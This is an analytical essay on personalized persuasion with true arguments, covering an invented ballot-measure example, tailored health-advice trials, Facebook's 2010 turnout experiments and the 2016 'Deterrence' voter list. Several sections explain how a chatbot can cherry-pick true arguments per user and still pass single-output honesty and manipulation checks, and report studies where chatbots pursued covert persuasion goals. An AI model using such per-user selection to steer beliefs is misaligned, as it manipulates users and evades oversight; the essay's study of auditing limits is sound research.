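# Personalized selection of truthful arguments and the limits of rules on single outputs

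## What a rule on single outputs checks, and what it cannot see

Personalized persuasion is the practice of choosing or writing a message based on what the sender knows about the reader. Political campaigns have long done this. In 1960 John F. Kennedy's campaign sent African American churches two million copies of a pamphlet about his support for civil rights, and in 2004 George W. Bush's campaign used direct mail to tell evangelical households about his opposition to gay marriage (Titova, *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, 2025). Conversational AI allows personalization on a larger scale, because a chatbot can hold a separate conversation with each of millions of people, while an article gives them all the same words (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, *Truthful AI*, 2021).

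Most proposed safeguards against manipulation by such systems examine one message at a time. A person or a program reads the message and checks that it is true, gives both sides, and offers reasons instead of playing on fear or guilt. A system can pass all of these checks and still pick, for each reader, the true arguments most likely to persuade them.

An *output rule* is a rule that someone can check by reading one output and the request it answers. "Say nothing false" is an output rule, and so is "give both sides". A *profile* is whatever a system knows or infers about a user, including stated facts, demographics, past conversations and predicted reactions. A *selection policy* is the procedure that determines which content each user gets. A policy written by hand can be very simple. *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* gives the example of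 software that presents the arguments for eating fruit only to users who say they eat none. Other policies are learned from data. For one experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers trained a reward model (a program that scores candidate replies) to select persuasive replies using each participant's starting attitude, their explanation of it, and nine pieces of demographic and political information.

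Researchers in health communication distinguish *targeting*, which means choosing which group of people receives a given message, from *tailoring*, which means choosing or writing content to fit one person's profile. The literature used the two words inconsistently for years, and *A Multimedia Interactive Education System for Prostate Cancer Patients* reports a proposal to define them in roughly this way. Kennedy's pamphlet was an example of targeting because the same text went to selected churches, while the fruit software tailors. Microtargeting is targeting with very small groups, which makes it harder to distinguish from tailoring. For example, *Online Political Microtargeting* (2025) describes parties choosing to tell families about family aid and students about student benefits.

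A *uniform message* is a single message that everyone receives. The *tailoring gain* is the extra persuasion that fitted messages achieve over the best uniform message. A comparison with a poor uniform message would credit tailoring with improvements that good writing alone could have made.

### Why designers check the text

Judging a message by its effect requires a model of the reader. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use the case of a chatbot that persuades people to count calories. One user reaches a healthy weight, while another, already underweight, gets worse, though the text may be the same in both conversations. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) scores likely harm on a seven-point scale and reserves the top mark for cases like advising a person with no income to take on major debt. A rater cannot give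 that mark without knowing the person's income.

Evans and colleagues rejected a standard against *damaging* falsehoods because an outside judge would have to trace causes and effects well beyond the statement, and would miss people who never realised that a system had deceived them. They based their standard on what the system said, forbidding "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a contemporary AI system could have recognised as such. They also described a wider ideal, broad truthfulness, which would rule out using true statements to mislead, but they thought it too vague to support precise standards. The narrow version they chose disregards why the system made a statement and how any particular listener reacts to it.

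They acknowledged that conversational AI could still learn about individual users and choose the statements most likely to convince each one, and that a system that made only verifiable claims could still cherry-pick its evidence. Their answer to cherry-picking was that users can ask follow-up questions.

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, defined rationally persuasive outputs as those that try to change a belief or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They defined manipulative outputs as those that exploit cognitive biases or misrepresent information in ways likely to degrade the reader's decision-making. Both definitions describe a piece of text, so a developer can have a language model use them to classify replies, which is one of the mitigations the paper proposes. They focused on "process harms", the damage that manipulation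 does to a person's reasoning whatever happens afterwards, partly because people agree more readily about these than about outcomes, and partly because they are easier to remedy.

On this scheme, El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalization as the lowest risk. Their example is a system designed to persuade people to take the train instead of the car. It tells a traveller in a hurry about the train's speed and a traveller worried about the climate about its smaller footprint. Neither traveller's reasoning suffers, so the low ranking seems right for one message to one traveller. They list cherry-picking under changes to the "choice environment", with an intermediate risk. A system that cherry-picks differently for each reader does both at once, but they rank the two separately. They do warn that personalization can make manipulative techniques more effective.

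Privacy is another reason for designers to check only the output text. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes detectors for signs of psychological risk that run on the AI's responses, not the user's messages, and presents this as a protection for users. A detector that judged tailoring would instead have to collect the user's profile.

Developers and researchers have since widened output rules in both directions. On honesty, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, as reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), forbids creating false impressions, even through technically true statements or selective emphasis. That is close to the broad truthfulness that Evans and colleagues had put off, and that *Artificial Influence* (2023) described as needing significant work before anyone could apply it.

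*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In the conversations about public policy, a language model acting as judge checked each chatbot reply for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the researchers told the chatbot to use such cues, and in 8.8 per cent when they gave it only a covert goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in how far they moved people on policy, and both moved them further than static information cards did, so the cue count was a poor guide to persuasion. None of the eight cues concerns which argument a given person gets, and the judge would find nothing to count in a reply made up of calmly worded, well-chosen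 true reasons.

### A ballot measure with eight true arguments

An invented example shows how much these checks still allow. A city votes on a housing measure. Four true arguments support it and four oppose it, and a chatbot that explains the measure must put exactly two of each into every message. Half the voters rent and half own their homes. The table shows how far each argument moves a reader, towards "yes" for the first four and "no" for the last four.

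| Argument | Renters | Homeowners |
|---|---|---|
| For 1: it caps yearly rent increases | 6 | 1 |
| For 2: it pays for storm-drain repairs | 2 | 5 |
| For 3: it funds insulation for owner-occupied houses | 1 | 4 |
| For 4: it merges two city housing offices | 1 | 1 |
| Against 1: it raises the property tax | 1 | 6 |
| Against 2: it allows taller buildings on streets of single houses | 1 | 4 |
| Against 3: the rent cap leaves out newer flats | 4 | 1 |
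| Against 4: it ends the city's rent rebate | 5 | 1 |

The example assumes that a message moves a reader by the sum of its two "for" numbers minus the sum of its two "against" numbers. This is a simplification, because real arguments interact. For example, a reader may discount a weak objection that appears next to a strong reason.

Suppose first that the chatbot draws two arguments in favour and two against at random. For a renter, the four arguments in favour average 2.5, so two of them add 5 on average. The four against average 2.75, so two of them subtract 5.5. The renter therefore moves by -0.5 on average. A homeowner gains 5.5 and loses 6, so also moves by -0.5.

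Suppose the "yes" campaign chooses one message for everybody. Added across the two groups, the arguments in favour score 7, 7, 5 and 2, and those against score 7, 5, 5 and 6. The campaign does best with the two highest-scoring arguments in favour, For 1 and For 2, and the two lowest-scoring arguments against, Against 2 and Against 3. This message moves renters by 8 − 5 = +3 and homeowners by 6 − 5 = +1, an average of +2.

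Finally, suppose the chatbot fits the message to the reader. Renters get For 1 and For 2 with Against 1 and Against 2, the tax and the tall buildings, which don't trouble them much. They move by 8 minus 2, or +6. Homeowners get For 2 and For 3 with Against 3 and Against 4, two drawbacks that fall on tenants. They move by 9 minus 2, or +7.

| Selection policy | Renters | Homeowners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
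| Random draw | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| Best uniform message | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Fitted message | +6 | +7 | +6.5 |

The tailoring gain is 6.5 minus 2, or 4.5. Its size is arbitrary because the weights are made up. Akbulut and colleagues note that experiments on real personalization conflict, with some finding a clear gain and others only a small one.

Every message in the example passes the three checks. All eight arguments are true, each message has two arguments for each side, and each argument gives a reason that bears on the vote, in plain words and without threats or flattery. The messages also pass a more exact check of balance. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tests how language models present a fixed set of facts once an institution has given them a goal. It scores selection as the share of the favourable facts that a message includes minus the share of the unfavourable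 ones. For the ballot measure, that score is 2/4 - 2/4 = 0 for any reader under any of the three policies.

The balance rule restrains the campaign mostly when every voter must get the same message. If a message could carry two arguments for the measure and none against, the best uniform message would move the average voter by 7 points and fitted messages would move them by 8.5. Requiring two objections reduces the effect of the uniform message by 5 points and that of the fitted messages by only 2, because a campaign that knows its reader can always find objections that the reader does not mind. In this example, the rule raises the tailoring gain from 1.5 points to 4.5.

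This problem differs from three related ones. Lying, which *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) classes as fabrication, puts false content into a message, but nothing in these messages is false. A checker with the full list can count the facts left out of one message, but here every message, including the random draws, leaves out two on each side. Wording effects come from how a writer presents a fact, as when "just $8,900" stands for a maximum of $8,900 (an example from Giannouris and colleagues), but here each argument has the same wording for everyone who receives it.

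Anthropic's wider rule against selective emphasis comes closer to catching the chatbot. A renter who reads only about property tax and tall buildings may well get a false idea of how the measure would affect renters. If the renter had written "I rent a flat, how does this affect me?", a checker with the list of arguments could tell from the request and reply alone that the reply omits the end of the rent rebate. If the chatbot had instead inferred from an address or an old conversation that the reader rents, the checker would see nothing to suggest that the rebate mattered to this reader.

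A single transcript also does not show which selection policy produced it. The fitted policy sends every renter the message with For 1, For 2, Against 1 and Against 2. A random draw from the 36 possible messages would produce it once in 36 times. An editor who printed the first two arguments of each list for the whole city would also produce it, and this would not particularly help the "yes" campaign, since the message moves homeowners by -4. An auditor who knew the weights and whether the reader rented or owned would have some reason to doubt the random draw, but none to doubt the editor. The difference between the policies shows in the message that the homeowner next door received. Catching it takes a *policy-level rule*, which an evaluator can apply only by comparing outputs across users or over many runs.

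Auditing a real chatbot is harder than this, because the auditor would have no table of 36 messages to check against. Older forms of personalization choose from a fixed set, as a search engine does when it ranks results, so an auditor can probe the system and list its outputs. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, points out that no such list exists for a generative system, because a user's history changes the whole range of things the system might write.

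The result also holds in Titova's model, which has neither the adding-up nor voters who take whatever they read at face value. A challenger's policy lies somewhere on a line from -1 to 1, with every position equally likely beforehand, and the existing policy is at 0. He may be vague but may not lie, so he can tell voters that his policy falls within a range only if it does. Left-leaning voters would like a policy at -0.2, right-leaning voters would like one at 0.4, and he needs both groups. He cannot win with public statements, because any belief that makes one group prefer him to the existing policy makes the other group reject him.

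He can win if he advertises to each group privately. He tells left-leaning voters that his policy lies between -0.4 and 0.2, and right-leaning voters that it lies between -0.4 and 0.8, sending each message only when it is true. Each group works out correctly what to expect from its range, finds the gamble exactly as good as the existing policy, and approves. Both statements are true whenever his policy lies between -0.4 and 0.2, a stretch of 0.6 on a line of length 2, so his chance of winning rises from 0 to 30 per cent. The voters in this model reason perfectly and understand how he chooses his messages, but he can still win because neither group knows what he told the other. Titova's remedy is to publish all the advertisements. The model has no balance rule, so it cannot show how well one would work, but it does show that truthful messages and careful readers are not enough to prevent this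 outcome.

Evans and colleagues were also counting on users to ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change the user's mind. This question works fairly well with the ballot chatbot. The fitted message moves a renter by +6, but reading all eight arguments would move the renter by 10 minus 11, or -1, so a truthful system would have to answer that research probably would change the renter's mind. However, the renter has to think of asking, and the truthful answer would be the same for many people who got a random draw. The answer therefore shows that the message was incomplete, but not how the chatbot chose it. Evans and colleagues also suggest a more direct question, whether the system selected a statement in order to convince the user of something. They class the answer as a statement by the system about itself, and they say that until researchers have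 reliable tools for looking inside a model, evaluators can judge such statements only on indirect evidence, which will often be insufficient.

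## Health advice fitted to the reader

Health researchers have tested selection policies on real people since the late 1980s. Their programs ask a person about smoking, diet, exercise or cancer screening and then assemble advice to suit the answers. Because the writers try to keep the advice true and want to help, these programs show what fitting a message to its reader can do without any intent to deceive.

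### How a tailored program works

A typical program collects the reader's profile through a questionnaire. It then applies decision rules to the answers to select passages from a library that the researchers wrote in advance.

*Decision Support and the Effectiveness of Web-based Delivery and Information Tailoring*, a study of bowel cancer screening, describes one such library. The researchers started from a psychological model of why people take up screening and chose one statement for each of several factors in it, such as the belief that screening works. Each statement had its own series of prewritten messages, running from "reinforcing" to "motivating", and the participant's rating of the statement determined which one appeared. Every message favoured screening, encouraging participants whose rating already did and giving the others a reason to reconsider.

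Larger programs build their advice from many small passages. Strecher, Shiffman and West (2005), in *Randomized controlled trial of a web-based computer-tailored smoking cessation program*, tested materials that the software could combine in more than 10^30 ways, not counting differences in names and numbers. Nobody could read all those versions, but reviewers could read the passages and, separately, the rules for combining them.

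In 2008, Hawkins, Kreuter and colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies of tailoring and described three strategies, which are summarised in *This Just In* (2009), a research digest from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Personalization*, which has a narrower meaning here than in "personalized persuasion", signals that the message is for this reader, for example by using their name or saying that it was written just for them. *Feedback* tells readers about themselves by reporting their own answers, comparing them with other people's, or evaluating them. *Content matching* selects material according to what the reader knows, believes and feels able to do.

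A sample CDC message about exercise uses all three. It begins with personalization, in the phrase "Based on the information you provided". Next comes feedback that the reader exercises less than the Surgeon General recommends and has mentioned wanting to be a better role model for their two children, having little time and fearing injury. The message ends with content matching, a list of ways to deal with the lack of time and the risk of injury.

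Content matching is the part that resembles the ballot chatbot. According to CDC's summary, it should act on the beliefs and skills that are "most needed or most likely to produce success". Need and likely success are different criteria. A program that selects by need explains patches to a smoker who doesn't know how to use them, while one that selects by likely success shows whatever has worked on similar smokers, whether or not this smoker already knows it. For a smoker who wants to quit, both will often pick the same passage, so a health researcher has little reason to separate them. For the ballot chatbot the two criteria conflict, because the "yes" campaign most wants to leave out the end of the rent rebate, which a renter most needs to hear about.

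### How much tailoring adds

*Does tailoring matter?* (Noar, Benac and Harris, 2007) pooled 57 studies of tailored print materials, with 58,454 participants in total. The average correlation between receiving the tailored material and changing the behaviour was r = .074, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If half of all participants changed their behaviour, and the two groups were the same size, this would mean that about 53.7 per cent changed in the tailored group and 46.3 per cent in the comparison group. The same r gives a smaller gap for rarer outcomes, such as giving up smoking for months.

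*A meta-analysis of computer-tailored interventions for health behavior change* (Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi, 2010) covered 88 programs on smoking, physical activity, diet and mammography, and found a significant average effect for each. For mammography, *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA* gives the meta-analysis's figures as 56 per cent of people keeping to regular screening with tailoring and 50 per cent in control groups, which works out to an r of about .06. Effects shrank after programs ended. Programs that kept reassessing people and updating the advice did better over time than programs that assessed them once. A chatbot that learns more about its user in every conversation resembles the programs that kept updating, though none of these trials involved a chatbot.

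These averages probably overstate the gain from tailoring, because many trials compared tailored messages with something weaker than a good uniform message. Noar and colleagues found that the effect differed significantly by type of comparison. *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* reports that tailored messages led to significantly more physical activity in all six trials where the control group got no message or one on another subject, but in only one of six where the control group got a generic message about physical activity. Results in four of the second six trials at least leaned towards tailoring, and small trials can miss a real effect. Still, much of the apparent benefit of tailoring may come from getting any message on the subject.

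The review *Tailored and targeted health communication* found that tailored messages generally make people think more than untailored ones do, but that an untailored message that happens to suit a person has similar effects. Tailoring may therefore work by giving more people a message that fits them. If so, it should help little where one message already suits nearly everyone, and more where readers differ a lot, as the renters and homeowners did.

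### Two trials with smokers

The 2005 trial by Strecher and colleagues shows how hard it is to isolate this gain. They recruited 3,971 people in England and Ireland who had bought a particular nicotine patch and signed up for free online support. A computer randomly assigned them to one of two websites. The tailored one used each person's smoking history, motives for quitting and expected difficulties, and sent newsletters and emails over ten weeks. The other looked much the same and covered similar ideas, but did not use this personal information.

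After twelve weeks, 22.8 per cent of the people who had logged on to the tailored site reported at least ten weeks without smoking, compared with 18.1 per cent of those who had logged on to the other site. That is about one extra quitter for every 21 smokers, or an r of about .06. Only 43 per cent of the people who received the twelve-week survey answered it, and the researchers counted the rest as smokers. The response rate was about the same in both groups, so nonresponse alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Nobody tested whether the reported quitters had stopped smoking.

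A bigger problem for measuring tailoring is that the two sites differed in other ways. The control group received no newsletters. People in the tailored group could also name a friend, who was emailed advice on supporting them. Some of the 4.7 points may come from that friend's support or from hearing from the program more often. Wangberg, Nilsen and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of Tailoring in an Internet-Based Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, observed that few researchers had tried to separate the effect of tailoring from that of the other parts of an online program.

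Project Quit, a trial with 1,866 smokers from two American health plans, came closer. Strecher, McClure and colleagues (2008), in *Web-Based Smoking-Cessation Program*, gave everyone free nicotine patches and a tailored program, and varied five features of the program, each in two versions. Three of the features concerned how closely the text was tailored to the reader. One of these was a story about somebody who had quit. In the shallow version, the story matched only the reader's name and gender. In the deep version, it also matched their age, ethnicity, marital status, number of cigarettes, biggest obstacle and reason for quitting, among other things. The researchers tested 16 of the 32 possible combinations, selected so that they could still estimate the effect of each feature separately.

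Quit rates rose with the number of deeply tailored elements, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *project quit*, a summary of the trial. This is better evidence for tailoring than the 2005 result because the extra emails and the helpful friend don't confound the comparison. But even the shallow version was tailored, so the trial shows that more tailoring works better than less, not how much tailoring improves on a good uniform message.

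The same researchers examined how the program worked in *The Role of Engagement in a Tailored Web-Based Smoking Cessation Program* (Strecher, McClure and colleagues, 2008). The odds of having quit after six months were 18 per cent higher for each of the program's five sections that a smoker had opened. Smokers who are more motivated to quit may also open more sections, so this alone is weak evidence that the sections helped. But the researchers assigned versions of the program at random, and people who got the deeply tailored advice on overcoming obstacles opened more sections. When the program released its sections week by week, the analysis suggested that deep tailoring kept people reading because they felt the text had been "written personally for me".

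Tailoring may work partly by holding the reader's attention, apart from any better reasons it gives. The researchers made up the success stories, and in the deep version the invented quitter resembled the reader in a dozen ways. A rule against falsehood would allow such a story only if readers could tell that the person in it was invented.

### When a language model writes the advice

*Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports a randomized trial of tailoring by a language model. The researchers randomly assigned 915 American adults aged 45 to 75 who had not been screened for colorectal cancer to four groups. The first got no message, the second got patient education material written by experts, and the third read a single message that GPT-4.1 had tailored to their demographics. The fourth talked with a GPT-4.1 chatbot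 that followed the style of motivational interviewing, a form of counselling that works through a person's mixed feelings and respects their right to decide. The researchers measured participants' intention to get screened, which is easier to change than behaviour.

This design can compare a tailored AI message with a good leaflet, which is what a clinic would want to know. It can't measure the effect of tailoring, because no group read an untailored message by GPT-4.1. If the model's message did better than the leaflet, the reason could be the tailoring or the model's way of writing. The profile was also less detailed than in the smoking trials, where the programs asked people about their motives and obstacles.

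Using a language model also changes what an outsider can inspect. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) compares two ways of sending personalized health messages. In the older one, an algorithm selects a technique, such as prompting someone to set a goal, and a fixed template supplies the words. In the other, a language model can choose the technique and write the message in one step. According to the study, the language model's lack of transparency makes it difficult to use in regulated health settings.

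### Reviewing the messages and reviewing the rules

In the older kind of program, a clinician can approve every passage in the library without knowing who will read it. Suppose a screening program has three accurate passages. The first explains that screening finds cancers early, when treatment works better. The second explains that the test takes a few minutes at home. The third explains that most positive results turn out not to be cancer, and that the follow-up examination carries a small risk.

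Two sets of rules can choose differently from the same library of clinician-approved passages. One set shows the passage about harms to people who say they are worried about harm. The other shows those people the passage about early detection, and shows the passage about harms only to people who say they have already decided to take the test. Under the second set, the people most likely to be put off by the harms never read about them.

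A careful reviewer of a program like this could also ask for its written rules and would see the problem in a few minutes. A language model may have no written rules, and in that case the reviewer could only compare outputs across users, which is slower.

### Why a ban on tailoring would go too far

A policy-level rule requiring every reader to get the same message could avoid these problems, but it would also forbid a lot of good advice. Doctors ask about a patient's other medicines before recommending a new one, and teachers try a different explanation when they see that a pupil is stuck. Both would be worse at their jobs if they stopped tailoring what they say.

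Among the people Project Quit turned away as ineligible, 23 per cent had a medical reason not to use nicotine patches, so advice to use the patch, which is good for many smokers, would be bad for them. A uniform leaflet could list every exception, but then everybody would have to read the whole list to find the one that applied, and the Project Quit materials already came to about 16 printed pages. A ban on tailoring would also take away cheap help. Strecher and colleagues estimated in 2005 that telephone counselling usually cost $150 to $250 per smoker, while a tailored website with enough users could cost less than $1.

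The stop-smoking programs are benign because the reader asked for the advice, knows it is fitted to them, and shares its goal. People in the 2005 trial had bought patches, planned to quit within a week and signed up for help. They had just filled in a questionnaire, so they could expect their answers to affect the advice, and a program that uses feedback repeats those answers back to them. A reader who knows the advice is fitted to them can make allowances, such as remembering that a friend might get different advice. And when smokers want to quit, a program that picks the passage most likely to make them quit serves their own goal.

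Even these trials do not fully meet the three conditions. The participants in 2005 did not know which of the two websites they were using, as is normal in a trial. In Project Quit, the health plans searched medical records for likely smokers and wrote to them, so they had picked out these readers before any of them had asked for anything. The plans then wrote again to people who had neither declined nor started to enrol. Neither departure seems serious, since nobody got the program without enrolling and every participant was at least seriously considering quitting.

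Screening is a harder case because an adult who has never been screened may not have got round to it, or may have considered it and decided against it. A program that answers every doubt with another reason to get screened treats these two people alike. Its designers may well be right that screening would be good for both, but only the first shares that goal. A reviewer could check the text to see whether the program says its advice is fitted to the reader, and the request to see whether the reader asked for advice, but neither check would necessarily show which of the two people was reading.

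## A true voting reminder shown only to some people

The screening programs chose which of several passages each reader saw. A simpler kind of selection uses only one message, and the sender decides who gets it. An experiment on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections gives an idea of how many votes that decision could affect.

### Facebook's turnout experiments

Every adult in the United States who opened Facebook on 2 November 2010 took part in the experiment, which Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) report in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*. Facebook randomly assigned about 60 million of them (98 per cent) to see a "social message" at the top of their News Feed. It encouraged them to vote and had a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button, a count of the people who had clicked it, and photographs of up to six friends who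 had done so. Another 611,000 saw the same message without the photographs, and a control group of 613,000 saw no message.

The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records instead of relying on what people said about themselves. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who got the social message than in the control group, with a standard error of 0.17 points, so the true effect could plausibly lie between about 0.06 and 0.72 points. The message without faces had no measurable effect (0.00 points, with a standard error of 0.28). The effect therefore seems to have come mostly or entirely from seeing which friends had voted, rather than from the reminder itself.

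Bond and colleagues estimate that the social message directly brought out about 60,000 voters. This is well below 0.39 per cent of 60 million, or 234,000, because they counted only users they could match to a voting record. They multiplied the effect by the number of matched users, then divided by 0.40 because the 13 states that supplied the records hold about 40 per cent of the country's registered voters (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017, *Social influence and political mobilization*). For 2010 this gives 0.0039 × 6.3 million ÷ 0.40, or about 61,000. This calculation leaves out any effect on unmatched users, so the real number may be higher.

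The message also affected voting among recipients' friends. Because Facebook had assigned it at random, the researchers could compare the friends of people who got it with the friends of people who didn't. A user was about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote for each close friend who had received the social message. Close friendships were the fifth with the most interaction on the site. Messages to other friends made no difference to voting. With about ten close friends per user, the effect comes to about 280,000 extra votes, which brings the total to 340,000. The indirect figure is less certain than the direct one because it scales up a very small effect per friend.

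Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election with 15 million matched users. The raw difference in turnout was 0.17 percentage points and could have been due to chance. Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010, which makes the estimate more precise, raised it to 0.24 points, with a range from 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated that the reminder produced about 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 indirectly. The effect per person seems to have been smaller than in 2010, though the two estimates do not differ significantly. Facebook also had more users by 2012.

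Facebook's 2010 voting reminder worked equally well on liberals and conservatives, according to James Fowler, one of the researchers, in Live Science's *Facebook Friends Carry Huge Influence on Voter Turnout*. A reminder sent to everyone should therefore help both sides about equally, unless one side has many more supporters on the site.

### Leaving out the other side's voters

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, discussed the experiment in *Engineering an Election* (2014) and, for general readers, in The New Republic's *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*. He imagines a close election in which Mark Zuckerberg favours one candidate. Facebook again shows a voting prompt to tens of millions of users, but it predicts each user's party from their "likes" and withholds the prompt from those who disagree with Zuckerberg, rather than from a random group.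 Zittrain calls this *digital gerrymandering*, meaning that a site distributes information to serve its own ideological agenda.

Facebook would need to show the prompt to relatively few of its users to change the result of a very close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and so the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If the prompt raises turnout by 0.39 percentage points, it has to reach about 138,000 supporters of one candidate to bring out 537 extra voters. Predictions from likes are sometimes wrong. If one recipient in ten supports the other candidate, every ten extra voters add only eight to the lead, and the prompt has to reach about 172,000 people. With the same error rate and the 2012 estimate of 0.24 points, it has to reach about 280,000. These calculations leave out the effect on friends and assume that an effect from 2010 or 2012 would carry over to another election.

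A rule that judges single outputs gives an evaluator little basis for objecting to this reminder. Each copy is true, names no candidate and encourages something most people approve of. A strict rule against social pressure might prohibit showing friends' faces, but it would apply equally if everyone saw them. The people with the most reason to complain were not shown the reminder, so the rule has no output to assess in their case.

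Zittrain suggests that the main thing that might stop a company from doing this is the risk that angry users would leave. But users would have to find out first. When Google blacked out its home page logo in January 2012 to protest against an anti-piracy bill, everyone could see that it was taking a side. News feeds have no common version that users could compare theirs with to notice a change. The companies' terms also already let them arrange feeds as they like.

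He still opposes a law against it. In the United States, he argues, the First Amendment protects a company's choices about how to present content, and government interference would be especially risky where nobody claims the information is false. (The European Union has since passed rules on political targeting.) He prefers an idea from Jack Balkin of Yale Law School, the *information fiduciary*. Doctors and lawyers may not use the sensitive things they learn about people for outside purposes, and an online company could accept a similar duty, perhaps in return for tax breaks. It might have to keep records of new uses of personal data and let users switch personalization off. Most importantly, it would agree not to personalize content using any formula derived from its own ideological goals.

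The switch would give users a crude test, because a voter whom Facebook had left out would see the prompt in the unpersonalized feed. But the voter would have to think of trying it before the polls closed. The duty to give up ideological formulas is harder to check, because it concerns the company's reasons. If a platform reminded only users under 30, on the grounds that young people vote less, it would help whichever party is more popular with the young. The pattern of who saw the reminder could look much the same as if the company had set out to help that party.

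Selection can become skewed without any wish to exclude people. An article in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Essays & Scholarship* compares American states that give campaigns people's voting histories with states that don't. Poor people have voted less often, so they rarely appear in the models campaigns use to decide whom to mobilize. After states begin supplying these histories, campaigns become far less likely to contact the poor. Turnout among the poor is also lower in states that supply the histories, though other differences between the states might explain some of that.

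*The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* (Epstein, Newland and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Zittrain's scheme that would be even harder to detect. A platform could remind everybody to vote, but remind one party's supporters more often. An auditor who compared two users' screens on a single day might see the same reminder on both, and would have to count reminders over weeks to find the difference.

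To measure what reminders from a platform can do, the researchers built an imitation of Facebook and asked 534 American voters about an invented special election. Half of them saw three reminders in their feed, and the number in that group who planned to vote rose from 141 to 162. In the other half, who saw the same feed without reminders, it rose from 146 to 156. The difference is about 4 points, roughly ten times the effect in the 2010 experiment, but it is in what people said they would do. One of the reminders also used the participant's name and mentioned a recent natural disaster in their state, so it was more than a bare reminder. It is unclear whether real platforms do anything like this. The researchers report that they have documented partisan reminders in recent elections by monitoring the computers of more than 16,000 registered voters, but they make no specific claims about whether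 platforms use such reminders to manipulate votes.

### The "Deterrence" list of 2016

A campaign can also choose its audience to discourage people from voting. Twelve days before the 2016 presidential election, Bloomberg Businessweek published a report from inside Donald Trump's digital operation. An unnamed senior official told its reporters that the campaign had "three major voter suppression operations under way", aimed at idealistic white liberals, young women and African Americans (quoted in Political Wire's *How Trump Is Actively Trying to Suppress the Vote*, 2016).

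For Black voters, the main material was a 1996 recording in which Hillary Clinton, Trump's opponent, used the phrase "super predators". A staff member showed the reporters a cartoon that combined her real voice with the caption "Hillary Thinks African Americans are Super Predators". The campaign planned to deliver it through Facebook "dark posts", advertisements that only the chosen recipients could see. In another passage, which Election Law Blog reproduces, the official gives a reason for being confident: "We know because we've modeled this." The campaign also planned to send people in Miami's Little Haiti messages criticizing the Clinton Foundation's work in Haiti.

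Four years later Channel 4 News, a British broadcaster, obtained the campaign's database on almost 200 million American voters, part of which Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, had built. In 16 battleground states an algorithm had sorted voters into eight categories, including one called "Deterrence". The campaign's chief data scientist had publicly described this category as people the campaign hoped would not vote. The category contained 3.5 million Black Americans. In Georgia, Black people made up 61 per cent of the category and 32 per cent of the population, according to The National. Channel 4 News also saw a confidential document in which Cambridge Analytica said the campaign had targeted African Americans with the "Predators video" and had spent $55,000 on it in Georgia alone.

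Trump's re-election campaign called the report "fake news", and an aide who had handled data in 2016 said the campaign never used the material, according to MediaWell's *Cambridge Analytica and the RNC suppressed Black voters in 2016* (2020). Brad Parscale, who ran the 2016 digital campaign, said he was "nearly 100 percent sure" that it had run no campaigns aimed at African Americans, as The Times of Israel's *Trump’s 2016 team accused of deterring millions of Black Americans from voting* recounts. Parscale's claim is hard to reconcile with what his colleagues told Businessweek in 2016, or with the Cambridge Analytica document. The database is weaker evidence than the document, because it shows how the campaign classified people but not which advertisements each person saw.

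Nobody has measured whether any of it worked. Black turnout in Wisconsin fell by 19 per cent between 2012 and 2016, but it might have fallen anyway, because Barack Obama was on the ballot only in 2012. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) nonetheless cited the drop to claim that the scheme "objectively" worked. To isolate the effect of the advertisements, a researcher would need a comparable group of voters who didn't receive them, like the control group in Facebook's experiment. The official's model was a prediction, and the Benton Institute's *Trump campaign using targeted Facebook posts to discourage black Americans from voting* noted at the time that the effort might backfire and prompt some people to vote.

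The case only partly tests whether selection alone can be wrong, because some of the material was itself flawed. The cartoon's caption claimed that Clinton held a view about African Americans in general, which goes further than the recording. An evaluator who had the caption and the recording could catch that without knowing who saw it. But Clinton did say the words in the unedited clip, and voters can fairly consider what a candidate has said about crime. If anything is objectionable about sending the clip, it is that the campaign picked its audience from a list of people it hoped would not vote.

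### Can selection wrong anyone if the message is sound?

In the 2010 experiment, the control group of about 613,000 people missed a message that would have raised their chance of voting by 0.39 percentage points. On that estimate, around 2,400 of them would have voted if they had seen it. A voter left out in Zittrain's scenario misses the same thing. If he is wronged and the people in the control group were not, the wrong can't consist in what he missed, so it must have something to do with the rule that left him out.

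One possible problem is that the rule is secret. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects a person's decision in a way they are unaware of and could not easily become aware of. They argue that online manipulation works by finding and exploiting weak points in how a person makes decisions. On this view, a true message can still be manipulative if the reader cannot easily see how it is meant to influence them. This fits the "Deterrence" list quite well, because a voter who sees the Clinton clip can see that it argues against Clinton but not that the sender wants people like him to stay at home.

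It fits the voting reminder less well. Recipients can see what the reminder is meant to get them to do, and there is no influence to hide from the people who don't get it. Those people might have a complaint about secrecy, but it is hard to describe them as manipulated.

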